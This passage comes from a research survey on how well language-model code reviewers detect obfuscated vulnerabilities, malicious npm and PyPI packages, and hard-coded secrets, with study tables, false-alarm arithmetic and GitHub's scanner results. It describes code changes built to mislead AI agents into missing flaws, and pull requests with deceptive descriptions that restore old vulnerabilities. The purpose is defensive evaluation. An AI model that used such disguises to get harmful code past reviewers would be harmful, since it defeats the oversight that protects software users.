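A smaller study, Böke and Torka's *Digital Camouflage* (2025), did include harmless code, using 20 vulnerable and 20 safe functions written in C. They translated the functions with LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, into a form between source code and machine code, and obfuscated them in that form. They asked three models about each function three times and took the majority answer.

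| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 75% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Together, the models flagged 46 of 60 vulnerable cases before obfuscation and 50 after it. They also flagged 21 of 60 safe cases before and 42 after, so the main effect was to double the number of false alarms. ChatGPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that obfuscation led the models to pass vulnerable functions as safe, but its own figures show this only for ChatGPT-4o, which passed one more vulnerable function after obfuscation than before.

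The prompt makes even this hard to interpret. It told the models to look for "potential security vulnerabilities or signs of malicious behavior" and then to answer yes or no on whether the code was secure. A model might answer no because it had found the vulnerability, or because heavily disguised code reminded it of malware. A no for either reason would count as correct for a vulnerable function and as a false alarm for a safe one. The study therefore can't separate judgements about how the code functions from judgements about its intent. Its title refers to malware detection, but none of the functions had a label for malice.

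Böke and Torka also told the models when the code was obfuscated, so the study didn't test whether they would notice it themselves. The word "obfuscated" may have made them more suspicious. Newer models have replaced those tested, the sample is small, and a pull request would rarely contain code in LLVM's intermediate form. But the same rise in suspicion could explain why obfuscation seemed to improve detection when Li and colleagues counted a report of any vulnerability as correct.

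### Current agents on whole applications

The most recent evidence comes from *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, November 2026). JavaScript programs often reach users as source code, so attackers can have an AI agent search them for flaws. The researchers wanted to help developers make that harder.

Researchers collected 40 real applications, averaging about 37,000 lines, each with a vulnerability that became public only after the tested models were released, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four agents searched three versions of each application: the original, one from a conventional obfuscator, and one that the researchers had changed specifically to mislead agents. The agents could search files and run code, but not browse the web.

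| Agent | Model | Original | Conventional obfuscator | Purpose-built changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-6.1-sol | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 21 | 18 |
| ZCode | GLM-5.3 | 28 | 21 | 11 |
| OpenAnt | GPT-6.1-sol | 35 | 19 | 14 |

The table shows how many of the 40 known vulnerabilities each agent found, averaged over three runs. The conventional obfuscator cut detections by 20.0% to 47.5%, and the purpose-built changes cut them by 52.0% to 60.7%. Claude Code found all 40 vulnerabilities in the original programs but fewer than half after the purpose-built changes. Current agents are far better at this task than the models of 2025, but they still miss many more vulnerabilities when the code is disguised.

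The conventional obfuscator broke some programs, and the known exploits worked on only 37 of the 40 afterwards, so a small part of its effect may not have come from disguise. The purpose-built versions passed all 10,062 of the projects' own tests, and all 40 exploits still worked, so those flaws were certainly still present when the agents missed them.

The purpose-built changes also led the agents to make more false reports. Codex's precision, the share of its reports that the researchers confirmed as real flaws, fell from 82% to 59%, and Claude Code's fell from 78% to 49%. Conventional obfuscation had a mixed effect, and Codex's precision rose to 93%. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because every application contained at least one vulnerability.

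Disguised code was also more expensive to read. The cost of running Claude Code on the 40 programs rose from about $34 to $89 with the conventional obfuscator and $82 with the purpose-built changes. A reviewer with a tight budget for each pull request might give up sooner than these agents did.

Conventional obfuscation follows fixed patterns and more than doubled the size of the programs, so a reviewer should find it easy to notice and refuse. The purpose-built changes target the agent's reasoning and can look like ordinary programming, so a reviewer may have no reason to suspect a disguise. It helped a little when Tian and colleagues warned Codex that the program might contain such defences, as it then found 15 flaws instead of 12. When they also described the types of change and first removed comments and unused code, it found 17, still well short of the 25 in the original programs.

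The agents in this study had to search a whole program without seeing an undisguised copy. A model reviewer usually has less to read, and if someone obfuscates code that was previously readable, the diff shows both versions. A new file has no earlier version to compare. The agents were also looking for vulnerabilities in otherwise legitimate programs, which can be as subtle as a missing limit on the length of an input. A malicious payload may be easier to notice because it has to do something harmful, such as read a password or contact an outside server. Collections of real malicious packages are a better test of whether reviewers notice such behaviour.

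## How well models separate malicious software from harmless software

Most programs rely on packages that strangers have published on PyPI or on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. Attackers publish malicious packages there too, and security researchers keep copies of them. Several studies have mixed these copies with harmless packages and asked a model directly whether each one was malicious, which gives both recall on real malware and a false positive rate. Models reviewing pull requests are usually not asked about malice directly.

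### The first trials

*LLM-assisted Malware Review* (Plate, 2023) describes an early trial at the security company Endor Labs. Over several days, GPT-3.5 judged code from 1,874 newly published package files and flagged 34. Thirteen contained malware, one was a demonstration that opened an image on installation, and five contained obfuscated code that did nothing malicious. The other 15 were clear false alarms, mostly because the model saw only a fragment of the file. Plate leaned towards counting the five obfuscated files as correct, since such code deserves a closer look.

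Nobody reviewed all the files that GPT-3.5 had labelled harmless, so its recall is unknown, but spot checks found some malicious files it had missed. In one case, the model accurately explained how a package gathered login files for the games service Steam and sent them to a web address, but it failed to judge the intent and concluded that the code was not malicious.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested 5,115 packages, 2,180 of them malicious. Its workflow, SocketAI, has a model write several reports on each file, criticise them and then write a final one. GPT-4 missed 90 malicious packages and raised 3 false alarms, while GPT-3.5 missed 52 and raised 195. In 173 of those 195 false alarms, GPT-3.5 had invented the threat, usually in a nearly empty file. One file contained only the words "place holder", and GPT-3.5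 described it as code that probably sent system information to an outside server. The researchers left out large packages to save money, so these results cover only the smaller, easier ones.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) gave three models the differences between consecutive versions of a package. All three models caught all 209 malicious samples. Out of 2,000 ordinary updates, GPT-4o flagged 8, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 16, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 75.

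Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, compared 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. Two of the detectors, SocketAI and IntelGuard, ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, found 44% of the malicious packages, while IntelGuard found 94%. Guo and colleagues attribute SocketAI's low detection rate partly to its self-criticism step, which often lowered correct scores, and partly to a limit of 20 files per package. IntelGuard looks up similar cases in a knowledge base drawn from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks. It also asks the model to judge intent by checking whether the code's behaviour matches the package's stated purpose.

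The newest figures come from *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), which tested three inexpensive models on 2,442 malicious and 2,442 harmless files from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026. In the simpler of two methods, the researchers used a short prompt to have the model rate how malicious each file was.

| Test | Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
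| Wyss and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100% | 0.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, SocketAI | GPT-4.1 mini | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, IntelGuard | GPT-4.1 mini | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, all files | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, files over 25,000 tokens | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's main weakness was large files, which made up 7% of the malicious set but about a third of the model's misses. About 30% of large files were too long for the model to read at once. The researchers counted these unread files as judged harmless, because a scanner working at this scale would let them through. Their tool, CASHEWS, decodes disguised text, splits up combined files and, if the result is still too long, sends the model only the three most suspicious parts. It raised recall on large files to 80.7%, at nearly twice the cost.

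GPT-5.6 Luna flagged at most one of the 2,442 harmless files, but the sample is too small to show whether the model could satisfy PyPI's administrators, who want a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. Even if it raised no false alarms in this sample, its true rate could be as high as 0.12% at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 0.01% with the same confidence, it would have to review about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm.

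Weaker models can raise far more false alarms than stronger ones. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models, most of them small, with various prompts and settings. In 51% of the combinations, more than half of the flagged files were harmless. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect, but this test used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files.

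The same researchers also ran a larger test, in which the models had to identify which of 47 warning signs appeared in each of 370 malicious packages. The models found only 30% of the cases of encoding used as a disguise, though 89% of their reports of it were correct. They found 66% of the cases of hidden code execution. A model can apparently detect that a package runs hidden code without listing the encoding as a warning sign.

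### How much code to show the model

A payload may be a few lines among thousands, so people building a detector have to choose which code to show the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) began *MALTOTAL* with a pilot study of 250 malicious projects, 50 in each of five programming languages. They showed each project to DeepSeek-V3 at three levels of context: the whole repository; every file that calls a sensitive function, such as one that runs commands or opens a network connection; and a "slice", the smallest piece of code that contains the complete malicious logic.

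| Shown to the model | Too long to read | Missed, among those read | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 25.2% | 4.1% | $10.72 |
| Files with sensitive calls | 9.6% | 3.4% | $2.21 |
| Slice | 0% | 0.5% | $0.25 |

Most of the difference in misses came from JavaScript, where the model missed 16.3% of the repositories it could read and 2.0% of the slices.

The researchers cut the slices by hand, so a person had already found the malicious code, which is much of a reviewer's job. The pilot also contained no harmless code, so it could not measure false alarms.

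The full system, MalTotal, cuts its slices automatically. It searches for calls to about 2,800 sensitive functions, works backwards to collect the code that could affect each call, and asks the model whether the resulting slice is malicious. Zhao and colleagues tested this system on harmless software as well:

| Language | Malicious | Harmless | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 | 3,256 | 96.9% | 95.7% |
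| JavaScript | 3,438 | 6,107 | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| PHP | 143 | 143 | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| Java | 75 | 75 | 88.0% | 97.1% |
| Go | 80 | 80 | 87.5% | 95.9% |

The precision looks high partly because so much of the test set was malicious. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 4% for Python and JavaScript. If only 1 Python package in 1,000 were malicious, precision would fall from 95.7% to about 2%.

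Slicing cut the cost of analysing 2,168 repositories from $86.25 to $5.19. It also raised recall on Python from 91.2% to 96.9% compared with showing the model whole files. But in a test on 500 samples, recall was only 84.2% when the slices contained just the lines directly involved, compared with 93.2% when they included whole functions.

MalTotal then scanned about 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338. The researchers had chosen repositories with signs of faked popularity, where malware is presumably more common. The system flagged 1,553, and manual review confirmed 564 as malicious and previously unknown. Another 502 were false alarms, mostly legitimate tools such as remote administration programs and system monitors.

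The remaining 487 were openly labelled as security research, penetration testing or malware collections. Their code may be identical to an attacker's, and a slice leaves out the project description that explains why the code is there.

### Why a package is easier to judge than a small diff

A whole package usually contains more evidence than a pull request. In the collection that Guo and colleagues assembled, 72% of the malicious packages abused install scripts, which npm runs automatically during installation. About two-thirds both collected information about the machine and sent it elsewhere. Each of these actions can have an ordinary explanation, but the combination is much more suspicious. The detectors in the study caught an average of 40.0% of packages with data collection alone, 72.2% of those with data sending alone and 85.4% of those with both.

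An attacker's package may also contain little besides the payload. The malicious packages in the study by Ryan and colleagues had a median length of 36 lines. Many packages belong to known families, in which attackers publish the same payload under new names, so a model may have seen something very similar before.

A pull request to the online shop might contain only one step of an attack, such as code that reads customers' email addresses. The code that sends the addresses out might already be in the repository or arrive in a later change. Most of the lines in the pull request might belong to a genuine feature.

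Wyss and colleagues argue that models are better suited to reviewing changes than whole packages, because they perform worse on long inputs. In their sample, a plain diff was on average 78.8% smaller than the package. MalTotal's results support the claim about input length. But Wyss and colleagues' diffs compare one published release with the next, so they usually contain the whole attack. A small pull request is just as easy to read but may contain too little evidence for a verdict. Datadog, by contrast, has tried extending its pull-request reviewer to whole packages.

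### Does obfuscated mean malicious?

In the study by Wyss and colleagues, models reviewing heavily obfuscated code often cited the obfuscation itself as a sign of malice and explained only superficially what the code did. This worked because 186 of the 209 malicious samples were obfuscated. A rule that flagged all obfuscated code would have caught 89% of the malicious samples without analysing the payload.

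That rule would fail on the larger collection. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of their malicious packages used no evasion technique, and their counts imply that at most 19% contained obfuscated code. They suggest that attackers don't bother with evasion because npm doesn't scan packages before publishing them, so simple attacks still work.

The rule would also flag legitimate software. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) describes an earlier survey of the 100,000 most popular websites, which found that 38% of scripts were minified and fewer than 1% were obfuscated. Packages may differ from websites, so these figures support only a rough estimate. Suppose that 19% of malicious packages and 1% of harmless ones are obfuscated, and that 1 package in 1,000 is malicious. Out of a million packages, the rule would catch 190 malicious ones, miss 810 and raise 9,990 false alarms, for a precision of about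 2%. If the detector also mistook minified code for obfuscated code, and 38% of harmless packages were minified, it would raise about 380,000 more false alarms.

Zahan and colleagues told their models not to report minified code, which should prevent many of these false alarms. But *Backstabber's Knife Collection* notes that attackers have inserted extra code into minified files, so ignoring such code altogether would be a mistake.

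Encoded text is weak evidence too. One older detector in the comparison by Guo and colleagues counted Base64 strings, but harmless packages contained more of them than malicious ones. Executing text as code is a better sign of malice. The CASHEWS tool reported this in 205 of the malicious files and 28 of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 7. That is far below the invented ratio of 1,000 used earlier for decoding and executing a string, although the tool's category is broader. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, a ratio of 7 raises the odds that a flagged file is malicious to only about 1 to 140.

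Noirot Ferrand and colleagues give a real example of a resulting false alarm. A model flagged the harmless package @kittycad/lib, which has more than 5,000 downloads a week, merely because it stores a program for a background task as a Base64 string. The start of the string decodes to `/* roll`, apparently a comment left by Rollup, a common tool for combining JavaScript files. The paper also reports that the models Wyss and colleagues tested consistently flagged a disguised program that only displayed "Hello, World!", much like the Python greeting in the shop's pull request.

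A model that relies on appearance can also reach a correct verdict for a poor reason. In a malicious package called regve, CASHEWS could not decode the payload and cut most of it out to save space. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rating of the package then rose from 0.3 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 means clearly malicious, even though the model had less of the payload to read. A verdict like this can be used to block the package, but a team that has already installed it can't learn from the verdict what the code may have stolen.

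The same model also made the opposite mistake, classifying one heavily obfuscated package as "likely a legitimate commercial library for Google Ads". After CASHEWS decoded the disguised text, the model detected that the package sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address, and it changed its verdict.

### Copies, wrong labels and familiar malware

Malware collections contain many copies of the same payload, because an attacker can publish it under hundreds of names. A model that recognises the payload then scores hundreds of successes. Of the 209 malicious samples that Wyss and colleagues used, 163 appear to come from a single campaign to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The models also caught all the other 46, but with so few samples, they could still miss up to 6% of such attacks, at 95% confidence. If all 209 samples had been unrelated, that limit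 would be 1.4%.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues started with 7,262 malicious packages, discarded those without a JavaScript payload and repeated samples from the same campaign, and kept 2,442 files. Their recall figures are therefore more likely to reflect performance on different attacks.

Some labels are also wrong. Guo and colleagues had three experts review 7,787 packages that their sources listed as malicious, and removed 1,367 in which no two experts agreed on a recognisable malicious action. They had already discarded 1,502 placeholders, which npm leaves behind when it removes a malicious package. Without this cleaning, a detector that correctly judged a package harmless could be scored as having missed malware.

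Another problem is that a model may have seen published malware in training, so it might recognise a package from a security company's blog post instead of judging the code. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by comparing packages published before May 2024 with 260 malicious packages published after January 2025, too late to be in either model's training data.

| Model and language | Recall on older packages | Recall on newer packages |
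|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, JavaScript | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o, Python | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o, JavaScript | 91.9% | 90.4% |

There were 130 newer packages in each language, so the largest drop, six percentage points, amounts to about eight packages. The models may have done better on older packages partly because they had seen them in training, but attackers' methods also change over time. Recall stayed above 90% on malware the models couldn't have seen, so they probably don't rely mainly on memory.

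A system that looks up past cases can benefit from familiarity without any training. IntelGuard's knowledge base may describe some of the packages it was tested on. If so, its 94% recall partly measures how well it finds the right report. Looking up past reports is useful for scanning public packages, because attackers reuse code so often. It would help less with a payload written for a single company's repository, which might not resemble anything in the published reports.

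## How well models find hard-coded secrets

Hard-coded secrets are far more common than malicious code, so the code a model reviews for an ordinary team will probably contain a password at some point, though the model may never be given a disguised payload. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey in which 30.3% of developers had come across a leaked secret. GitGuardian, a company that searches public GitHub repositories for secrets, found more than 10 million in 2022, according to *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* by Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023).

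Simple programs called secret scanners have searched for hard-coded secrets for years, quickly and cheaply. A language model is worth adding only if it finds secrets the scanners miss or removes some of their false alarms.

### Patterns and entropy

Many secrets come from a particular service, such as Amazon or the payment company Stripe. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) calls these provider secrets, and calls the rest, such as private encryption keys, generic secrets. Scanners find provider secrets with patterns such as this one for Stripe keys, which Basak and colleagues quote and which ignores capitalisation:

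```
(sk|pk)_(test|live)_[0-9a-z]{10,32}
```

The pattern matches `sk` or `pk`, then `test` or `live`, then 10 to 32 letters or digits, with underscores between the parts. Ordinary code rarely contains such a string by chance. But the pattern also matches a dummy key whose last part is all 1s.

To find passwords, scanners look instead for revealing names nearby, such as `password`, and for strings that seem random. The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy:

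```
H = − Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)
```

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c. The word "password" has eight letters. The s appears twice, so its fraction is 1/4, and each of the other six letters has a fraction of 1/8. The entropy is therefore 1/4 × 2 + 6 × 1/8 × 3 = 2.75 bits per character.

| String | Entropy (bits per character) |
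|---|---|
| `xxxxxxxx` | 0 |
| `tiger` | 2.32 |
| `password` | 2.75 |
| `ThisIsAReallyLongString` | 4.09 |
| `2b95710rD1e6287e69Z8f2E24373449d879b70c7601B3x9` | 4.12 |

A scanner that flagged everything above 3.5 bits would flag only the last two strings. It would miss "tiger", the database password in MITRE's example, and raise a false alarm over a harmless phrase. Basak and colleagues use the last two strings to make this point, but they seem to have swapped the scores, giving the phrase the higher one. The scores are nearly equal anyway, because entropy measures only how varied the characters are, and a phrase with mixed capitals can be as varied as a random token. A random hexadecimal key scores lower than the phrase, since it draws on only 16 characters and so can't exceed 4 bits.

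### Why scanners raise false alarms

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories. For an answer key they used SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 strings that 761 patterns had picked out of those repositories. Two researchers had checked the strings by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets, or 4,457 without repeats. Five of the nine scanners show the range of results:

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
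|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| An unnamed commercial tool | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

Recall here is the share of the 4,457 different secrets that a scanner found at least once. None of the nine scanners did well on both measures.

The researchers then read a sample of each scanner's mistakes. Many false alarms came from loose patterns. One scanner treated any name ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, so it flagged "testkey". Password patterns flagged `pwd`, a command that prints the current folder. Entropy checks flagged the long identifiers that GitHub gives to commits, which look random but are public. Attempts to avoid false alarms also made scanners miss secrets. The scanner ggshield skipped HTML files, which were among the five file types with the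 most secrets.

The precision figures may be slightly too low, because any alert that matched nothing in SecretBench counted as false, and SecretBench contains only secrets that its own search patterns could find. The tools have also changed since 2023.

A pattern often checks the characters around a key as well as the key itself, but the people who write patterns tend to test them on keys in quotation marks. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) found a problem with this testing by placing artificial keys in 12 kinds of surroundings and running three scanners on them: Gitleaks, TruffleHog and Mishra's own GitHub Autopilot.

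Autopilot's patterns caught at least 99.7% of the keys in ten of the settings, but only 52% of keys that ended in a hyphen. The patterns would therefore miss about 1 in 64 keys from the email service SendGrid. Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it otherwise recognised when a comma or closing bracket came directly after the key. TruffleHog had neither problem, but it recognised only six of the ten key types in the comparison when each key stood alone. It looks for some keys in pairs, and it detected Amazon's once the matching second key was present. Mishra declines to rank the scanners, because ten key types are too few to show a reliable difference.

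Mishra also ran the tools on real code from three well-known open-source Python projects. Autopilot raised 10 false alarms, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27. Of Autopilot's ten, six were copies of a template web address showing where a user name and password should go, three were sample passwords in documentation, and one was a list of permitted characters. A person would dismiss all ten at a glance, and a language model might be able to as well.

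### Letting a model judge the candidates

Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested this on SecretBench in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*. They used the 761 patterns to find candidate strings, then gave a model each string with a 200-character window of the surrounding code and asked it to label the string as a secret or not.

The researchers prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with no labelled examples, one, or several. They also fine-tuned (further trained) five much smaller models on 24,000 labelled candidates. The test set had 3,000 candidates, half of them secrets.

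| Model | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision if 15% are secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 86% | 82% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, several examples | 95% | 93% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no examples | 90% | 78% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3, several examples | 99% | 79% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 98% | 99.7% | 99% |

Only about 15% of the candidates in SecretBench are secrets, so the last column recalculates precision for that mix, assuming recall and the false positive rate stay the same. More than half of the alerts from GPT-4o without examples would then be false. That is still a large improvement on the patterns alone, which would have a precision of 15%.

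The fine-tuned Llama model raised only 4 false alarms and missed 37 secrets. Before fine-tuning, and without examples, it did barely better than guessing. A small model that a company can run on its own computers can therefore learn this task well, at least on data like SecretBench.

The model may do less well on new code. Each secret in SecretBench appears more than three times on average, and the researchers split the data at random, using 12,000 of the 15,000 secrets for training. The model had therefore probably seen many of the test strings, with their labels, during training. The results also exclude any secrets that the 761 patterns missed. About 92% of the real secrets are private keys, API keys or authentication tokens, which tend to have a recognisable form, and only 150 are passwords.

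Some of the remaining errors depend on what counts as a secret. SecretBench labels certain public keys as sensitive, and the model treated them as harmless, which Rahman and colleagues consider reasonable. They also count it as a success that the model did not flag a login function comparing the user's entry with the fixed password "password", reasoning that such a string lacks the randomness of a real secret. That judgement is more doubtful, because a fixed password in a login check is one of the two variants in MITRE's catalogue, however simple the password is.

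### When nobody points to the string

In that study, pattern matching had already found each suspicious string, whereas a model reviewer has to notice it among everything else in the change. The closest published test of this seems to be *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that test gave a model each of the 224 Python files in three open-source projects, with a prompt that listed hard-coded secrets among many kinds of security problem. The models were Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, run on a gaming laptop.

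All three models often reported code that loads passwords from a `.env` file as containing a hard-coded secret. Developers keep this settings file on their own machines, and loading passwords from it is a standard way to keep them out of the source. Adding the `.env` file itself to the repository would be a concern, but the agent read only Python files. The models also mistook standard constants for secrets, including `calendar.MONDAY`, Python's constant for Monday.

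The study doesn't show how many real secrets the models would have found, because its answer key was the medium- and high-severity findings from Bandit, a static analyser, and these had no category for secrets. The paper's false alarm rates are also inconsistent, ranging from 14% to 89% in the results table, depending on the model and project, and from 49% to 90% in the text. These are shares of the models' reports that Bandit did not also make, so they aren't false positive rates in the usual sense.

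These models are far behind those in commercial reviewers. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024 and Gemma 3 from early 2025, and the versions that run on a laptop are small. None of the three found more than a quarter of what Bandit reported in any project. Claude Opus 5.5 found all 40 known vulnerabilities in the undisguised programs that Tian and colleagues used. A current model would be very unlikely to mistake a weekday for a password, so the study is better evidence about small local models than about model reviewers in general.

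Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, used much stronger models on the code that a large organisation's websites send to visitors' browsers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 247 possible secrets, and GPT-5.5 agreed on 207 of them. After human review and additions, the final list had 194 secrets, including 27 that a person found and Claude missed. Claude's recall was therefore at most 86%. Gorijala doesn't score Claude as a detector, since it helped build the list, and the list omits any secret that both Claude and the human analyst missed. The best scanner that only read the code found 36.6% of the secrets.

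Unlike a typical diff, this code had been combined and compressed by build tools. Many of its secrets were added only during the build or later, so they were never in the developers' source files and no one reviewing a pull request could have caught them.

No public study appears to have planted realistic secrets in pull requests and counted how often a general-purpose model reviewing the code comments on them. For a product like Copilot, such a test would partly measure the pattern scanner that runs alongside the model.

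### GitHub's figures

GitHub began using a language model to find passwords in 2024. According to its *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, the first version, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, did reasonably well on the company's own test cases but failed badly in some customers' repositories, which contained unusual file types. GitHub then collected more varied tests, improved the prompt and had GPT-4 check the smaller model's findings. By general release, false alarms had fallen by up to 94% in some cases, and GitHub reports that this reduction caused the system to miss very few real passwords. Asking the same model several times and taking a vote made no real difference to precision.

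In June 2026, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* described a further check, in which a model looks at how the code uses each suspected secret. The check removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed were false. Because the set contained no real secrets, a filter that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. GitHub says detection stayed strong but gives no figure.

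GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* reports a later test that cut false alarms by 95% on a prepared dataset. It does mention recall, which stayed above a minimum that the company had set in advance but doesn't disclose. The resulting precision is also unknown, because it depends on what share of the original alerts were real. If 40 of every 100 alerts were real, removing 95% of the false ones would raise precision from 40% to 93%. If only 10 were real, precision would rise from 10% to 69%. Both calculations assume that the filter keeps every real secret.

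GitHub has since built its own classifier for secrets, which it says cut median scanning time by 86% and raised "weighted acceptance" by 11.5%. Weighted acceptance can't be converted into precision or recall without further detail.

GitHub says such figures are hard to produce because developers' responses to alerts don't reliably show which alerts were correct. A developer may close an alert because the key has been replaced, because the team accepts the risk, or just to get on with other work. GitHub also found that a model sometimes assessed the wrong string. When the flagged value had an unremarkable name, the model might discuss a nearby one called `example_token` instead and give a plausible explanation unrelated to the alert. Teams should check that a reviewer's comment about a secret refers to the right line.

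### What the diff can show

A model can make better use of the surrounding code than a pattern can. Suppose the shop's pull request contains these four lines, with the file path after each:

```
password = os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"]     # config/production.py
password = "your-password-here"          # docs/example.py
password = "green-kettle-41"             # tests/test_login.py
password = "green-kettle-41"             # config/production.py
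```

A crude scanner might flag all four lines because of the variable name. The first contains no secret because the program reads the password from the machine's settings when it runs. The second is plainly a placeholder. The last two are identical, and only their file paths suggest that one is a made-up test value and the other is the password to a real database.

How the program uses a value is often the most useful clue to whether it is a secret. GitHub gives its model a small selection of code that shows, for example, whether a string ends up in a login request or a database connection. A random-looking string that only labels a product is probably an identifier. GitHub found that including whole files or repositories added noise and cost, and that code from the same file was enough to resolve most false alarms. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, widening the window of code from 200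 to 300 characters also helped only slightly.

These clues can mislead. To save computing time, GitHub stopped its password detector from scanning code files with "test", "mock" or "spec" in their path, because it expected them never to contain real credentials. That assumption is usually fair, but real passwords sometimes end up in test files. If "green-kettle-41" is also the production database password, the third line is as dangerous as the fourth. A model can notice the match only if it sees both lines.

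Realistic placeholders are hard to filter out, even without a deadline. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of chatbot conversations about code for keys that users had pasted in. The researchers used pattern matching to find 1,380 conversations, then used a small classifier, trained on artificial examples, to remove those that seemed to contain only placeholders. They read the remaining 209 and found real secrets in 111. A large language model would probably do better than that classifier, which relied mainly on the statistical properties of the text.

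### Whether the key still works

A working key and a cancelled one look the same. When GitHub first scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it found more than 20,000 secrets. About 18,000 of these secrets were in five repositories, and all 18,000 were inactive. They included cancelled credentials and realistic fakes, which GitHub needs to test its secret scanner. More than 2,000 others might still have worked, and GitHub took nine months to deal with the whole backlog.

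GitHub's engineers checked which keys were live by testing them with the services that had issued them. To test one of GitHub's own tokens, for example, they could send a single harmless request for the user's name. A successful response meant the token worked, a rejection meant it was invalid or cancelled, and they treated any other response as inconclusive. They also involved the company's lawyers and privacy staff, because even this small test uses a credential that may belong to somebody else. A model reviewer can only guess from the diff whether a key is live, but it could in principle receive the results of such checks, which are now built into GitHub's scanner.

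The guess matters less for a new pull request than for an old backlog. A key added this morning is more likely to work than one that has sat in a repository for ten years, and asking the developer takes a minute. The reviewer should therefore lean towards commenting unless the value is obviously a dummy.

By the time a reviewer reads a pull request, the secret is already in the branch, and it stays in the project's history even if the developer deletes the line. In a public repository, a stranger may have copied it within minutes, so the team has to replace the secret even if the reviewer refuses to merge the change. A scanner that blocks the secret before it reaches the repository is more useful here than even the best reviewer. GitHub offers one, called push protection, for the formats it can recognise.

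### The reverse of a payload

Developers who hard-code secrets usually aren't hiding anything, unlike those who disguise a payload. A key may have a well-known prefix and sit next to the word `password`, and the code around it does what its description says. A reviewer therefore mostly needs to recognise the string, and rarely needs to judge the developer's intent.

A reviewer could catch nearly every leaked key and still be poor at noticing malicious code. Attackers mostly want other people's credentials, and a change that steals them, for instance through a project's automated workflows, doesn't need to contain a secret itself.

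The main exception is a password that someone plants as a back door, to log in to the finished product later. It can be any word, even one as simple as "tiger", with low entropy and no provider's prefix, so neither of the scanners' main methods is likely to catch it. A model could recognise it from the way the login code uses it, but the fixed password that Rahman and colleagues' best model passed as harmless was also in login code.

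## What simulated pull-request reviews show

Researchers test how models judge a whole pull request, including its possibly dishonest description, by submitting harmful changes to copies of real projects and recording how the model responds. They know what is wrong with each change, so they can measure recall.

Most of the harmful code in these simulations is readable code that removes or weakens a check, and almost none of it is encoded or obfuscated. In the online shop, for instance, a change might remove the check that stops customers from opening other people's orders. Customers would still see their own orders, so the existing tests might all pass. The simulations therefore measure whether a reviewer understands what a change does and questions its purpose, but provide little evidence about whether it notices unreadable text. A line that decodes and executes a Base64 string would probably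 stand out more than most of these changes.

### Undoing old security fixes

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, reversed 150 published fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, which restored the original vulnerabilities. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write titles and descriptions for these changes in 15 styles, each giving a supposedly legitimate reason for the change. This produced 2,250 pull requests. In one, the diff replaced a safe way of starting another program with one that lets an attacker add extra commands, and the description presented this as routine tidying.

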